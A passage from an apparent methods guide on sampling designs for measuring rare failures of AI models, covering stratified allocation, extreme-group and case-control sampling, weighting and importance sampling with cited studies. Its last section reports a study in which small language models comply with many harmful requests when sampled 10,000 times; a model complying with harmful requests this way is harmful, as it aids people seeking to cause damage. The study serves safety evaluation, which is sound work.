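Neyman allocation requires the failure rate in each stratum, which is what the evaluator is trying to measure. The evaluator can estimate these rates from a pilot, but the resulting allocation can be very poor when failures are rare.

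Suppose the evaluator in the four-band example starts with a pilot of 50 tests in each band. There is an 82% chance that neither of the two shorter bands will have a failure. A typical result would be 0, 0, 1 and 10 failures. The estimated standard deviation is then zero in the two shorter bands, so the Neyman formula assigns them no further tests, and all 9,800 remaining tests go to bands with 1% of the traffic.

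The evaluator would estimate a prevalence of about 0.038%, a quarter of the true 0.155%. The variance formula, using the estimated rates, would give a standard error of only 0.002 percentage points. The missed failures are in the bands that looked safe in the pilot.

Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, identifies the same problem in experiments that compare a treatment with a control. If all the pilot outcomes in one group are identical, the formula gives that group no observations in the main experiment. Yamin suggests a total pilot size of roughly n^(2/3) for a budget of n observations, which is about 460 of 10,000 tests. If the evaluator split these equally among the four bands, the shortest band would still show no failures 89% of the time.

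The damage can be large even when failures are fairly common. Morikawa and colleagues tested a classifier of online comments whose error rate ranged from 2.1% on the fifth of comments it was most confident about to 31.2% on the fifth it was least confident about. They tried a method that starts with a small pilot and then repeatedly adds a test wherever the estimated benefit is greatest. After 2,000 tests, its mean squared error was 34 times that of the ideal allocation. Equal allocation, which requires no estimates, was only 21% worse than ideal.

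Even when a small pilot shows some variance in every group, allocating tests according to its results can be less precise than splitting them evenly. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows this for two groups. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, it happens whenever one group's standard deviation is between 0.70 and 1.43 times the other's. The problem persists with larger pilots if outcomes occasionally take extreme values, as they do when failures are rare and nearly every outcome is a pass.

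Pooling the pilot with the later tests makes the estimated failure rate too low on average. A stratum that happens to show no failures in the pilot gets few further tests, so the misleading pilot result still makes up most of its data, whereas a stratum that happens to show too many failures gets many more tests, which dilute the error. The evaluator can avoid this bias by leaving the pilot out of the final estimate or by fixing its weight in advance.

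### Minimum allocations

The simplest remedy is to guarantee every stratum a minimum number of tests, whatever the pilot shows. Another reason Morikawa and colleagues recommend minimum quotas is that optimising a single average can leave small but important groups almost untested.

For estimating prevalence, each stratum's minimum number of tests should depend on its share of traffic. An evaluator could allocate half the budget proportionally and divide the rest according to the pilot. Every stratum then gets at least half the tests it would get under proportional allocation, so the variance can be at most twice as large, however misleading the pilot was. After the pilot with 0, 0, 1 and 10 failures, the standard error would be about 0.048 points, which is worse than the 0.039 points from ignoring the pilot but much better than missing three-quarters of the failures.

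To estimate the failure curve, each stratum should get a fixed minimum number of tests. With 100 tests in a stratum, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is at most 5 percentage points, and if there are no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 3%. In the example, 100 tests for the longest band use 1% of the budget.

The evaluator can also avoid treating any standard deviation as zero, instead of imposing a minimum directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues do this by adding 0.75 to every estimate. A pass-or-fail outcome can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so, apart from rounding, no question is more than 1.67 times as likely to be tested as another. An offset that large would be too cautious for the rare failures in the example, where the true standard deviations range from 0.03 to 0.4.

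Yamin instead calculates a range of plausible standard deviations for each of two groups and uses the midpoint. A band with no failures in 50 tests could have a failure rate as high as about 6%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.23. An evaluator applying Yamin's idea to this band would use the midpoint between 0 and 0.23, about 0.12, instead of zero.

### Strata that are too wide

A stratum's failure rate is an average over all the inputs in it, and very different curves can have the same average. A rate of 20% in the longest band could mean that 20% of conversations fail at every length within the band. It could also mean that 5% fail in the first four fifths of the band and 80% in the longest fifth.

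Random draws within a band also reflect its traffic, so most of them come from the end where conversations are more common. If the longest band runs from 200 to 2,000 turns but most of its conversations have fewer than 300, its failure rate is little evidence of how often the model fails at 1,000 turns. Plotting that rate at the band's midpoint would make the curve misleading.

An evaluator who has recorded the exact lengths can split a band afterwards, but only if the band contains enough tests. Of the 114 tests that Neyman allocation puts in the longest band, about 23 would fall in its longest fifth and only one in its longest hundredth. Where the curve might bend, narrower bands from the start are better. The evaluator could also skip bands and give each length its own sampling probability and weight, which is a form of importance sampling.

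Narrower bands leave fewer tests in each. With ten bands of 1,000 tests instead of four of 2,500, the standard error of a 20% failure rate rises from 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. For prevalence, Fogliato and colleagues expect more strata to increase the savings under proportional allocation, but this may not hold when the budget is small. Liu, Zou and colleagues describe a case where 100 tests had to cover 40 strata, and 30 of the strata got only two tests each. Halving the number of strata gave a more precise estimate. With ten length bands, a minimum of 100 tests per band would use only a tenth of a 10,000-test budget.

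## Oversampling extreme values of recorded inputs, and when to weight

An evaluator cannot set some input variables, such as a real user's distress, and a simulated user may behave differently. But if the logs of real conversations include X, the evaluator can use it to choose which conversations to grade, and a good choice can greatly reduce the number that need grading. Confounding remains, so the evaluator measures the observed failure rate at x, written r(x), which may differ from the failure curve f(x).

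### Which conversations to grade

For a fixed number of tests, the variance of an estimated slope is inversely proportional to the variance of X in the sample, so sampling conversations from both tails of X makes the estimate more precise. Suppose X is normally distributed across the logged conversations and the evaluator can grade only a tenth of them. The variance of X in the lowest 5% and highest 5% combined is 4.4 times that in a random tenth, so a random sample would need 4.4 times as many graded conversations to measure the slope equally precisely.

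Reuter and Schwabe (2023), in *Optimal subsampling design for polynomial regression in one covariate*, work out which cases to select when X is known for every case but outcomes are expensive to measure. They use D-optimality, which means they maximize the joint precision of all the estimated coefficients. The best selection takes every case within a few intervals of X and none outside them. Fitting a straight line requires two intervals, one at each end of the range of X, and fitting a quadratic curve requires at most three, usually at the two ends and in the middle.

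The table shows their results for an evaluator who grades 10% of the log. The last column shows how many times as large a random sample would need to be to match the best selection.

| Distribution of X | Curve | Taken from the low end | Taken from the middle | Taken from the high end | Random sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Line | 5% | none | 5% | 2.1 times |
| Exponential (long right tail) | Line | 6.1% | none | 3.9% | 2.1 times |
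| Uniform | Quadratic | 3.2% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 1.6 times |
| Normal | Quadratic | 3.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.4 times |
| t with 5 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | Quadratic | 5% | none | 5% | 3.3 times |

The first row gives 2.1 instead of 4.4 because the criterion also covers the intercept, which tail sampling does not improve. The savings grow as the evaluator grades a smaller share of the log. When the evaluator grades 1%, a random sample would have to be 4 times as large for the normal distribution with a quadratic curve, and 9 times as large for the heavy-tailed distribution.

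The middle group is there to detect a bend. The last row has no middle group because its end groups are spread out enough for a quadratic's bend to show within them. Omitting the middle group would be a mistake for a failure curve, because that design works only if the curve is quadratic over the whole range, and it leaves the central 90% of conversations ungraded.

A simpler rule is to take a third of the sample from each end and a third from the middle. For a quadratic model, Reuter and Schwabe found that this was at least 97.8% as efficient as the best selection for all three distributions they tried. They tested it only on symmetric distributions. Conversation lengths are often skewed, so an evaluator might apply the rule to the logarithm of length.

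These results assume that every outcome has the same variance, so with pass-or-fail outcomes, a tail where almost nothing fails provides less information than the results suggest. The longest conversations in a log may be automated scripts or recording errors, so the evaluator should look at them before relying on them to estimate a slope. Weighting can recover prevalence from this sample only if conversations outside the chosen intervals also get a small, recorded chance of selection.

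### Why extreme groups exaggerate correlations

Psychologists have long compared people who score very high on a trait with people who score very low, a design called the extreme groups approach. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) confirms that this makes a linear relationship easier to detect with a given number of participants, but warns that it inflates standardised effects, such as correlations, because they depend on how widely the trait varies in the sample.

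Suppose that conversation length and a severity score for the model's errors are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.3 in the full log. In a sample of only the longest 25% and shortest 25% of conversations, the correlation would be 0.39. With only the longest 5% and shortest 5%, it would be 0.55, and length would appear to explain 30% of the variation in severity instead of 9%. The slope, in severity points per turn, would be the same in all three cases.

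An evaluator should therefore report slopes in raw units, or failure rates at stated values of X. An odds ratio per 100 turns is safe, but an odds ratio per standard deviation of length is not, because the standard deviation in the 5% tails is 2.1 times as large as in the log. There is also a correction for correlations, which Karl Pearson published in 1903. If r is the correlation in the sample and u is the variance of X in the sample divided by its variance in the log, then

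correlation in the log = r / √(r² + u(1 − r²))

With r = 0.55 and u = 4.4, this gives 0.3. Preacher and colleagues had seen no recent study of extreme groups that used it.

The extra power comes from running a limited number of tests at the extremes. Discarding conversations from the middle after the evaluator has graded them only loses information, as does reducing exact lengths to "short" and "long". An old rule of taking 27% from each end applies to researchers who reduce the values to two groups this way and compare the group averages. If they keep the exact values, more extreme groups always give more power, provided the number of tests is fixed and the relationship is a straight line.

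### Selecting on the input or on the outcome

Taking too many long conversations doesn't distort the failure rate at any particular length. Suppose the evaluator selects a conversation with X = x with probability π(x), whether or not it contains a failure. The failure rate among the selected conversations at x is

r(x)π(x) / [r(x)π(x) + (1 − r(x))π(x)] = r(x)

Because the selection probability cancels, an evaluator who fits a curve of the right shape needs no weights, however skewed the sample is towards the tails.

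If failures have a higher chance of selection than passes, nothing cancels. Write π₁ for the chance of selecting a failure and π₀ for the chance of selecting a pass. Then

odds of failure in the sample = (π₁ / π₀) × odds of failure in the log

An evaluator who uses an automatic monitor to find interesting outputs can accidentally distort the measured effect of an input. Suppose the evaluator grades every flagged conversation and 1% of the rest. The monitor flags 1% of passing conversations at every length, but it catches 80% of failures in long conversations and only 40% in short ones. The odds of failure in the sample are about 40 times too high for long conversations and 20 times too high for short ones. Length would appear to double the odds of failure even if it had no effect.

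Oversampling by a risk score can also bias the curve, even if the score is based only on the input. If a classifier flags users' requests as risky, flagged conversations probably fail more often than others of the same length, so oversampling them raises the measured failure rate at that length.

The remedy in both cases is to weight each conversation by one divided by its selection probability. Here, flagged conversations get a weight of 1 and the others get 100. *Goodness-of-fit two-phase sampling designs for time-to-event outcomes*, a simulation study based on breast cancer data, recommends the same kind of weighting for a design that selects patients using a model of their outcomes. The paper notes that fitting the unweighted data can give biased estimates.

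### Keeping every failure and a few passes

Selecting on the outcome can be worthwhile if the evaluator does it deliberately and corrects for it. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design. Suppose an evaluator keeps every failure and a random 1% of passes, so that π₁/π₀ = 100. The failure rates in the four-band example would change as follows:

| Length band | Failure rate in traffic | Failure rate in the sample |
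|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.1% | 9% |
| Second | 0.3% | 23% |
| Third | 2% | 67% |
| Longest | 20% | 96% |

The rates are useless as they stand, and so are the differences between them. But in a logistic model, where the log odds of failure are a + bx, multiplying the odds by 100 only adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the intercept:

log odds in the sample = a + log 100 + bx

The correction leaves the slope b unchanged. If the evaluator fits −2.3 + 0.02x to the sample, with x in turns, the corrected fit is −6.9 + 0.02x. At 200 turns, the uncorrected fit gives a failure rate of 85% and the corrected one gives 5.2%.

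King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give a version of the correction for researchers who know the prevalence but not the selection probabilities. If p is the prevalence and q is the share of failures in the sample, the amount to subtract from the intercept is

log[((1 − p) / p) × (q / (1 − q))]

A million conversations in the four-band example would contain 1,550 failures. Keeping all the failures and 1% of the passes gives a sample of about 11,500, of which 13.4% are failures. The formula then gives log 100, the correct value.

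King and Zeng's data on wars contained 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. Someone adding a new variable to such data could avoid about 99% of the non-fixed cost of collecting it by keeping all the wars and a small sample of the rest. King and Zeng suggest that more than two to five non-events per event will seldom be worth collecting. If failures are the events and there are k passes per failure, the variance of an estimated log odds ratio is roughly proportional to 1 + 1/k when the effect is small, so five passes per failure give a variance only about 20% higher than an unlimited number would.

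Keeping every failure requires knowing which conversations failed, so if people have to grade the outputs, the design does not reduce the amount of grading. It suits cases where outcomes are easy to determine but X is hard to measure, as when automatic tests can check whether a coding agent's program works but a person has to read the session to rate the strength of a goal conflict.

User complaints are an easy way to find failures, but they can introduce a bias that the intercept correction doesn't remove. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of the population. The patients differ from the population in their willingness to seek care as well as in having cancer. Similarly, users who report failures may hold longer conversations than other users, which would make longer conversations appear more prone to failure. One solution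 in the hospital example is to compare the patients with people who took the same test and did not have the disease. For complaints, the nearest equivalent comparison group might be conversations that users rated favourably.

Even in a random sample, logistic regression also tends to underestimate the probability of rare failures when the sample contains few of them. In a simple case that King and Zeng analyse, the intercept is too low by roughly 0.5 divided by the number of failures. The estimated odds are then about 22% too low with two failures, but only about 3% too low with 15, which is small compared with the sampling error. King and Zeng provide a correction for this bias.

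### When X is expensive to measure

If outcomes and X both take effort to obtain, an evaluator can use two-phase sampling. They first record features that are easier to obtain for many conversations, then measure X on a subset that oversamples the conversations those features predict are likely to have extreme values. *Two-phase sampling* (2019), a set of teaching slides, gives the example of low potassium, which is more common in people who take thiazide drugs for blood pressure. Researchers looking for low potassium can oversample those people before doing any blood tests.

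*Flexible Two-Phase studies for rare exposures* (Wild, Andrieu and colleagues, 2008) addresses the risk of recruiting too few people in the rarest groups. In its design, researchers contact each person once, check an inexpensive proxy for the exposure, and decide immediately whether to collect the full data. They continue screening until they have the numbers they want. An evaluator could likewise use a simple classifier to screen conversations for goal conflict until there were enough likely conflicts for people to rate.

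How much this helps depends on how accurate the prediction is. Suppose predicted and actual X are normally distributed with correlation c, and the evaluator takes the top and bottom 5% by predicted value. The variance of X in the sample is then 1 − c² + 4.4c² times its variance in the log. This factor is 4.4 for a perfect prediction, 2.7 for a correlation of 0.7, and 1.3 for a correlation of 0.3.

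The prediction needs some data on X to begin with. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Semiparametric Inference for Data with a Continuous Outcome*, propose a probability-dependent design for biomedical studies:

1. Measure X in a simple random sample.
2. Use that sample to fit a model that predicts X from the outcome and the inexpensive variables.
3. Apply the model to everyone else, and measure X in a supplementary sample of people whose predicted values are very high or very low.

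In simulations with equal sample sizes, Zhou and colleagues found the design more efficient and more powerful than either simple random sampling or sampling based on the outcome alone. They also applied it to data from an environmental health study. There is no proof that this selection rule is the best one.

Because the predictions use the outcome, the second sample is not selected on X alone, and an ordinary unweighted regression could be biased. Zhou and colleagues developed an estimation method for this case. An evaluator can avoid this source of bias by predicting X only from the input, but the features the classifier relies on can still introduce bias. For example, if the classifier finds goal conflicts by looking for angry language, and anger makes the model fail more often at any given level of conflict, the sample will overstate r(x). The evaluator must then include anger in the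 regression or use weights.

### Weighting a curve of the wrong shape

The proof that selection on X needs no weights assumed that the fitted curve has the right shape. If the shape is wrong, weighted and unweighted fits give different estimates, even in very large samples.

Suppose conversations have three equally spaced lengths, and the evaluator grades the same large number at each. The failure rate bends upwards, but the evaluator fits a straight line:

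| Length | Share of traffic | True failure rate | Weighted line | Unweighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 1% | 0.95% | 0% |
| Medium | 9% | 2% | 2.9% | 4% |
| Long | 1% | 9% | 4.9% | 8% |

The weighted line is the straight line that best fits traffic. It is accurate for short conversations but badly wrong for long ones. The unweighted line best fits the sample, in which long conversations are as common as short ones. It is closer for long conversations but predicts no failures where 90% of the traffic is. Averaged over traffic, the weighted line gives the correct prevalence of 1.17%, while the unweighted line gives 0.44%.

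Neither line matches the failure curve, because the curve bends. Adding a term for the bend would make both fits reproduce the true rates at all three lengths, so the choice of weights would no longer matter.

Researchers disagree about what to do when the right shape is uncertain. King and Zeng lean towards weighting for samples selected on the outcome. They cite Xie and Manski, who showed that weighted estimates are slightly more robust than the intercept correction when the model is wrong, which King and Zeng consider very common in social science. They acknowledge that weighting is somewhat less precise, and that the usual standard errors for weighted logistic regression are severely biased and need correcting.

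Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2015), in *What Are We Weighting For?*, are more sceptical of routine weighting. They accept it for describing a population from an unrepresentative sample and for correcting selection on the outcome, but they dispute the common belief that, when effects differ between groups, weighting a regression to represent the population gives the population's average effect.

An example shows why. Suppose half of traffic is coding and half is casual chat, and each extra hundred turns adds 1 percentage point to the failure rate in coding and 3 points in chat. The average effect is 2 points. If length has four times the variance in coding that it has in chat, a regression with a separate baseline for each group but one shared slope gives

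(4 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 1.4 points

This happens even in a representative sample, because the regression gives more influence to the group in which length varies more. Weighting a skewed sample to match traffic would produce the same 1.4. The evaluator should instead estimate each group's slope separately and average the slopes by traffic share.

Weighting also reduces the precision gained by sampling the tails. In the three-length example, if all outcomes had the same variance, the weighted slope would need 2.4 times as many tests as the unweighted slope to reach the same standard error.

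For a failure curve sampled on X alone, an unweighted fit that is flexible enough to curve seems to be the better default. An evaluator who wants a single straight line to summarise traffic should weight the fit. Solon and colleagues recommend reporting both fits, since a difference too large to be due to chance suggests that the curve has the wrong shape or that the evaluator has misunderstood how the sample was selected.

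## Importance sampling of inputs and outputs

Stratified sampling gives every input in a stratum the same chance of selection. Importance sampling can give each input its own chance, usually a higher one where the evaluator expects failures, and then weights the results to match real traffic. The same method works for outputs. If a model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, the evaluator can sample answers from a less cautious version of the model and weight them to estimate the original model's failure rate.

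### The weighted estimate

Let x be a whole input, not just the value of one feature. Write p(x) for the probability that traffic produces it, f(x) for the probability that the model fails on it, and μ for the prevalence. The evaluator draws n inputs from a sampling distribution q(x), runs each once, and records yᵢ = 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Then

estimate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

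On average, each term equals Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × f(x). The q cancels, leaving Σ p(x)f(x), which is μ. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any q that gives a nonzero chance to every input in traffic on which the model can fail. Because y² = y for a pass-or-fail outcome, the variance is

variance = (1/n) × [Σ p(x)²f(x)/q(x) − μ²]

Setting q = p gives μ(1 − μ)/n, the variance of a random sample.

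### The best sampling distribution

Suppose the evaluator moves a little sampling probability from one input to another. Raising q(x) lowers that input's term in the sum at a rate of p(x)²f(x)/q(x)². If this rate differs between two inputs, moving probability towards the one with the higher rate reduces the variance. At the optimum the rate is the same everywhere, so

best q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x)

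If each input always gives the same result, f(x) is either 0 or 1, so its square root equals f(x) and the best q is proportional to p(x)f(x). Every draw is then a failure with weight μ. A single draw therefore gives the exact prevalence, but an evaluator who could sample this way would already know which inputs fail.

When results vary between runs, the square root matters a great deal. Substituting q = p(x)f(x)/μ into the variance formula gives

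variance = (1/n) × [μ × (share of traffic on which the model can fail) − μ²]

If the model can fail on any input, sampling in proportion to p(x)f(x) gives exactly the same variance as random sampling.

The earlier example of a classifier that flags 1% of conversations, containing 80% of all failures, illustrates this. The failure rate is 12.4% among flagged conversations and 0.03% among the rest. The table shows what happens with 10,000 tests:

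| Sampling rule | Share of tests on flagged conversations | Failures expected | Standard error of prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, q = p | 1% | 16 | 0.039 points |
| Proportional to p√f | 17% | 210 | 0.021 points |
| Proportional to pf | 80% | 993 | 0.039 points |
| Nearly all flagged | 99% | 1,228 | 0.175 points |

The third design finds 64 times as many failures as the first but is no more precise, because it leaves few tests for the unflagged conversations, where each failure gets a weight of about 5.

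In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, a post about measuring how much YouTube content breaks the platform's rules, Liu derives the square-root rule for a slightly different situation. A video either violates a policy or doesn't, so its result never varies, but the evaluator knows only a classifier's score. Some videos with the same score violate and others don't, so the best sampling rate depends on the square root of the share that violate.

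### Keeping the weights under control

A few large weights can dominate an estimate. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same. For the design that puts 99% of tests on flagged conversations, it is only about 100 out of 10,000, which is a clear warning. But it doesn't account for where the failures are, so it is only about 8,500 for the best design in the table, which is as precise as 35,000 random tests.

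Pinterest's prevalence-measurement system reports this diagnostic on its dashboards. For planning, Dobi and colleagues suggest putting the effective sample size into the ordinary standard error formula when violations are rare and the weights are not too variable. In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.043 points for the best design, about twice the correct value. The variance formula above is a better guide if the evaluator has even rough estimates of the failure rates.

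Some estimates divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

self-normalized estimate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Dividing by the average weight works even if the evaluator knows p(x) only up to a constant factor, for instance because nobody has counted the total traffic. The resulting estimate has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. If the evaluator knows the exact weights, their average should be close to 1 in a large sample, and the evaluator should check this before dividing.

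Mixing in ordinary traffic is the simplest protection against extreme weights. If a fraction λ of draws come from p and the rest from q, the sampling distribution becomes λp + (1 − λ)q, and no weight can exceed 1/λ. The variance is at most about 1/λ times that of a random sample. In the 99% design, replacing a tenth of the draws with ordinary traffic reduces the standard error from 0.175 to 0.053 points. Liu recommends a λ between 0.1 and 0.5 for YouTube, partly because people who upload violating videos may adapt to the classifier.

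### Searching for failure-prone maths problems

An evaluator who has no risk score can learn a sampling distribution from failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for school maths problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, where "five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000.

The researchers wrote nine templates with changeable names and numbers. In one, a fish of a given length has several smaller fish attached, and the model must calculate the smaller fish's combined length as a percentage of the large fish's length. Each template had about 100,000 versions, all equally likely in the target distribution. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and counted a failure when the majority vote over several answers was wrong or tied.

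Failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures came when two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. In a recipe problem, 86% of Qwen's failures came when the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1, apparently because the model converted the one cup of water into teaspoons.

The search for such values uses the cross-entropy method:

1. Start with every value of every parameter equally likely.
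2. Draw a batch of problems, run the model, and keep the failures.
3. Weight each failure by p/q and calculate how often each parameter value occurs among the weighted failures.
4. Move the sampling distribution a tenth of the way towards those frequencies. If the batch had no failures, leave the distribution unchanged.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten rounds, then mix in 10%, 30% or 50% ordinary sampling.

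Batches ranged from 500 to 100,000 problems. Small batches are of little use for very rare failures. At a failure rate of 0.03%, ten batches of 500 would contain one or two failures in total. The method also treats the parameters as independent. If the model fails only when two particular values occur together, the search will sample both values more often, but many of its tests will still include only one of them.

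#### How much it saved

Kim and colleagues report that the method needed up to 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. That figure comes from Gemini on one template. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with the largest votes and 10% ordinary sampling, the reduction ranged from none to 156 times, with a median of about 4.6 and a second-largest value of 17.

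The saving depended heavily on the number of answers per vote. For Gemini on the same template, it was a factor of 1.06 with four answers, 2.75 with eight, and 156 with 16. Kim and colleagues explain that voting removes random errors and leaves failures more concentrated. The variance formula suggests another reason. Their search aims for a distribution proportional to pf, which they describe as optimal, but it is optimal only when each input always gives the same result. A large vote brings the results closer to that condition. With single answers, aiming for p√f should work better.

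Voting also changes what the evaluator measures, because a user who asks once gets a single answer, and a 16-answer vote may fail much less often than one answer. The study counts a whole vote as one test, so for both methods the number of model runs is up to 24 times the number of tests.

#### The checks

Kim and colleagues checked their 99% confidence intervals by drawing 100 separate samples for each setting and counting how many of the resulting intervals contained a reference value based on a billion resampled draws. They reported only settings where 98% to 100% did. The check is demanding, but it excludes the settings where the method gave misleading intervals, and an evaluator with a new model and one sample couldn't apply it. The reported savings also use whichever batch size turned out best.

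The comparison excludes combinations with too few failures to give a reliable result, so the savings are untested where failures are rarest. On the fish template, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. An ordinary benchmark would not detect these differences, but even the lowest rate is about 25 times the five-nines level of 0.001%.

### Risk scores on content platforms

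Social media companies already have a risk score for most content, because they use classifiers to enforce their rules. Liu reports that importance sampling at YouTube more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and made the confidence interval more than 30% narrower. Narrowing the interval by 30% through sample size alone would take about twice as many reviews.

Pinterest draws a sample every day, with each item's chance of selection proportional to

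(number of views)^a × (risk score^b + a small constant)

The small constant allows items with a score of zero to be sampled. With b = 0, the score has no effect. Dobi and colleagues compared b = 0 with risk-weighted sampling over a year and found that risk weighting made the share of violating items in the sample 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high in three policy areas.

They say that this reduces the number of labels needed, and a simulation with invented data supports the claim. But we can't infer the size of the reduction from the increase in violations, as the example with flagged conversations showed. If the risk score were an exact probability of violation, b = ½ would be best and b = 1 would lose the entire gain. Real scores are rarely exact probabilities, so an evaluator should choose b by comparing the resulting standard errors.

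*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026), a replication study on models that classify code, tested 13 ways of choosing inputs on 17 fine-tuned models. Which methods worked well again depended on the goal. Measures of a model's uncertainty were good for finding failures early, but features based on its internal representation of the input were more reliable for estimating accuracy.

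Pinterest's system uses between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day per policy area. If errors on different days are independent, it can detect week-to-week relative changes in prevalence of about 5% to 6.5%. When the company updates its risk classifier, it checks that sampling with the old and new scores gives compatible estimates. A worse classifier should widen the confidence intervals without biasing the estimate, because the estimate uses the recorded sampling probabilities.

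Missing reviews can bias the estimate, though. Suppose reviewers start with the highest-scoring videos, to remove harmful ones quickly, and the evaluator calculates prevalence before they finish. The missing reviews are then mostly of low-scoring videos, and dividing the weighted total by the number reviewed gives the wrong answer. Liu recommends treating ranges of scores as strata and using the stratified estimate instead. This removes the bias if, within each range, violating videos are no more likely than others to be missing.

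### Importance sampling within strata

An evaluator can combine stratification with importance sampling by fixing the number of tests in each stratum and favouring risky inputs within it. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested this on six datasets with image and tabular classifiers. It allocated tests to each stratum in proportion to its share of traffic, since the failure rates aren't known in advance.

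Their measure of efficiency is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the design:

| Dataset and number of labels | Stratified only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 50 | not compared here | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default, 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Handwritten digits (Digits), 80 | not compared here | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10), 750 | not compared here | 1.62 | 1.59 |

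In the breast cancer data, the risk scores were so poor that importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling, but combining it with stratification did better than random sampling. On Digits, adding strata lost much of the gain from importance sampling. Fixing each stratum's share of the tests removes the variance caused by differences between strata, but it also prevents the evaluator from moving tests to the risky strata.

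Because of this trade-off, dividing conversations into flagged and unflagged strata and sampling each in proportion to its size would give up most of the possible gain from importance sampling. Strata based on something other than risk, such as conversation length, leave more room for importance sampling to help.

### Active testing

The designs so far fix the sampling distribution before the final sample. Active testing, which Kossen and others introduced in 2021, can update it after every label. The evaluator has a pool of N inputs but can obtain correct answers (labels) for only M of them. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the correct answer to each input. The evaluator draws an unlabelled input, favouring those where the surrogate's predictions suggest the tested model will do badly. The evaluator then obtains that input's label, retrains the surrogate on all labels so far, and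 repeats the process.

Because the pool shrinks and the probabilities change, the usual weights no longer work. If the m-th input had probability q of being the next one drawn, its weight is

weight = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

When all the remaining inputs are equally likely to be drawn, (N − m + 1)q and the weight both equal 1. Inputs that were less likely to be drawn than under uniform sampling get a weight above 1. The resulting estimate is unbiased even though earlier labels influenced later draws.

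The original method relied on updating the surrogate, but retraining a large surrogate after every label takes too much computation for language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) therefore built the surrogate once, by putting a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt, and left it unchanged. They also used surrogates much smaller than the tested model, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to test the 70-billion-parameter version.

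Across four text-classification tasks, with budgets of up to 400 labels, the squared error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling, so a random sample would need roughly one and a half times as many labels to match it. This saving is useful, but it was measured on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, not on searches for rare failures.

The method did badly in one case, when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate was used to test a model of the same size on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced this to incorrect labels. Of the 45 reviews with the largest losses, 75% were mislabeled. Both models were probably confident of the right answer on these reviews, so the sampling rule rarely chose them. When it did, a large false loss received a large weight. Removing the reviews with the largest losses solved the problem.

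Berrada and colleagues describe sampling in proportion to the expected loss as optimal. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the square root of the expected squared loss when the true loss is unknown. For a pass-or-fail outcome, this is √f, the same rule as before.

### Better samples or better use of the labels?

Predictions can also improve the estimate after sampling. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues replace each measured loss with

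measured loss − k × (predicted loss − average predicted loss in the pool)

If the sample happens to contain inputs with unusually high predicted losses, the correction lowers the estimate. With the best k and the same sampling distribution, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the variance by a quarter.

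When a method uses predictions for both sampling and correction, it is hard to tell which is responsible for the gain. Liu, Zou and colleagues separated the two by changing the sampling while keeping the estimator fixed, and vice versa. When they sorted answers into ten strata by automatic score and sampled proportionally, the best simple correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main comparisons, because stratifying had already used most of the information in the scores. The correction helped more when the strata were wider.

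They also tested an active method on 19 question-answering systems. It beat uniform sampling from the same pilot for 18 of them but beat simple proportional sampling within score strata for only four. Comparing it only with uniform sampling would have made it look much better than it was.

Learning the allocation from a pilot did help when it was moved partway back towards an allocation based only on scores. This lowered the error for 17 of the 19 systems compared with using scores alone, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On human preference data, the same approach helped in only one of eight configurations.

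For rare failures, choosing which inputs to test matters more than correcting the estimate afterward. In the flagged-conversations example, a correction based on the flag would reduce the variance by no more than about 10%, the same as proportional strata.

### Rare failures on a single prompt

Importance sampling of inputs doesn't help if the evaluator wants the failure rate on one particular prompt. Random sampling would mean running that prompt repeatedly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes doing this 10,000 times for each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

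Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their automated judge can make mistakes, so some of those harmful answers may be safe. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of perfectly safe prompts would have at least one answer flagged as harmful.

To avoid so many runs, they sample answers from an altered model and give each answer the weight

weight = probability of the answer under the original model / its probability under the altered model

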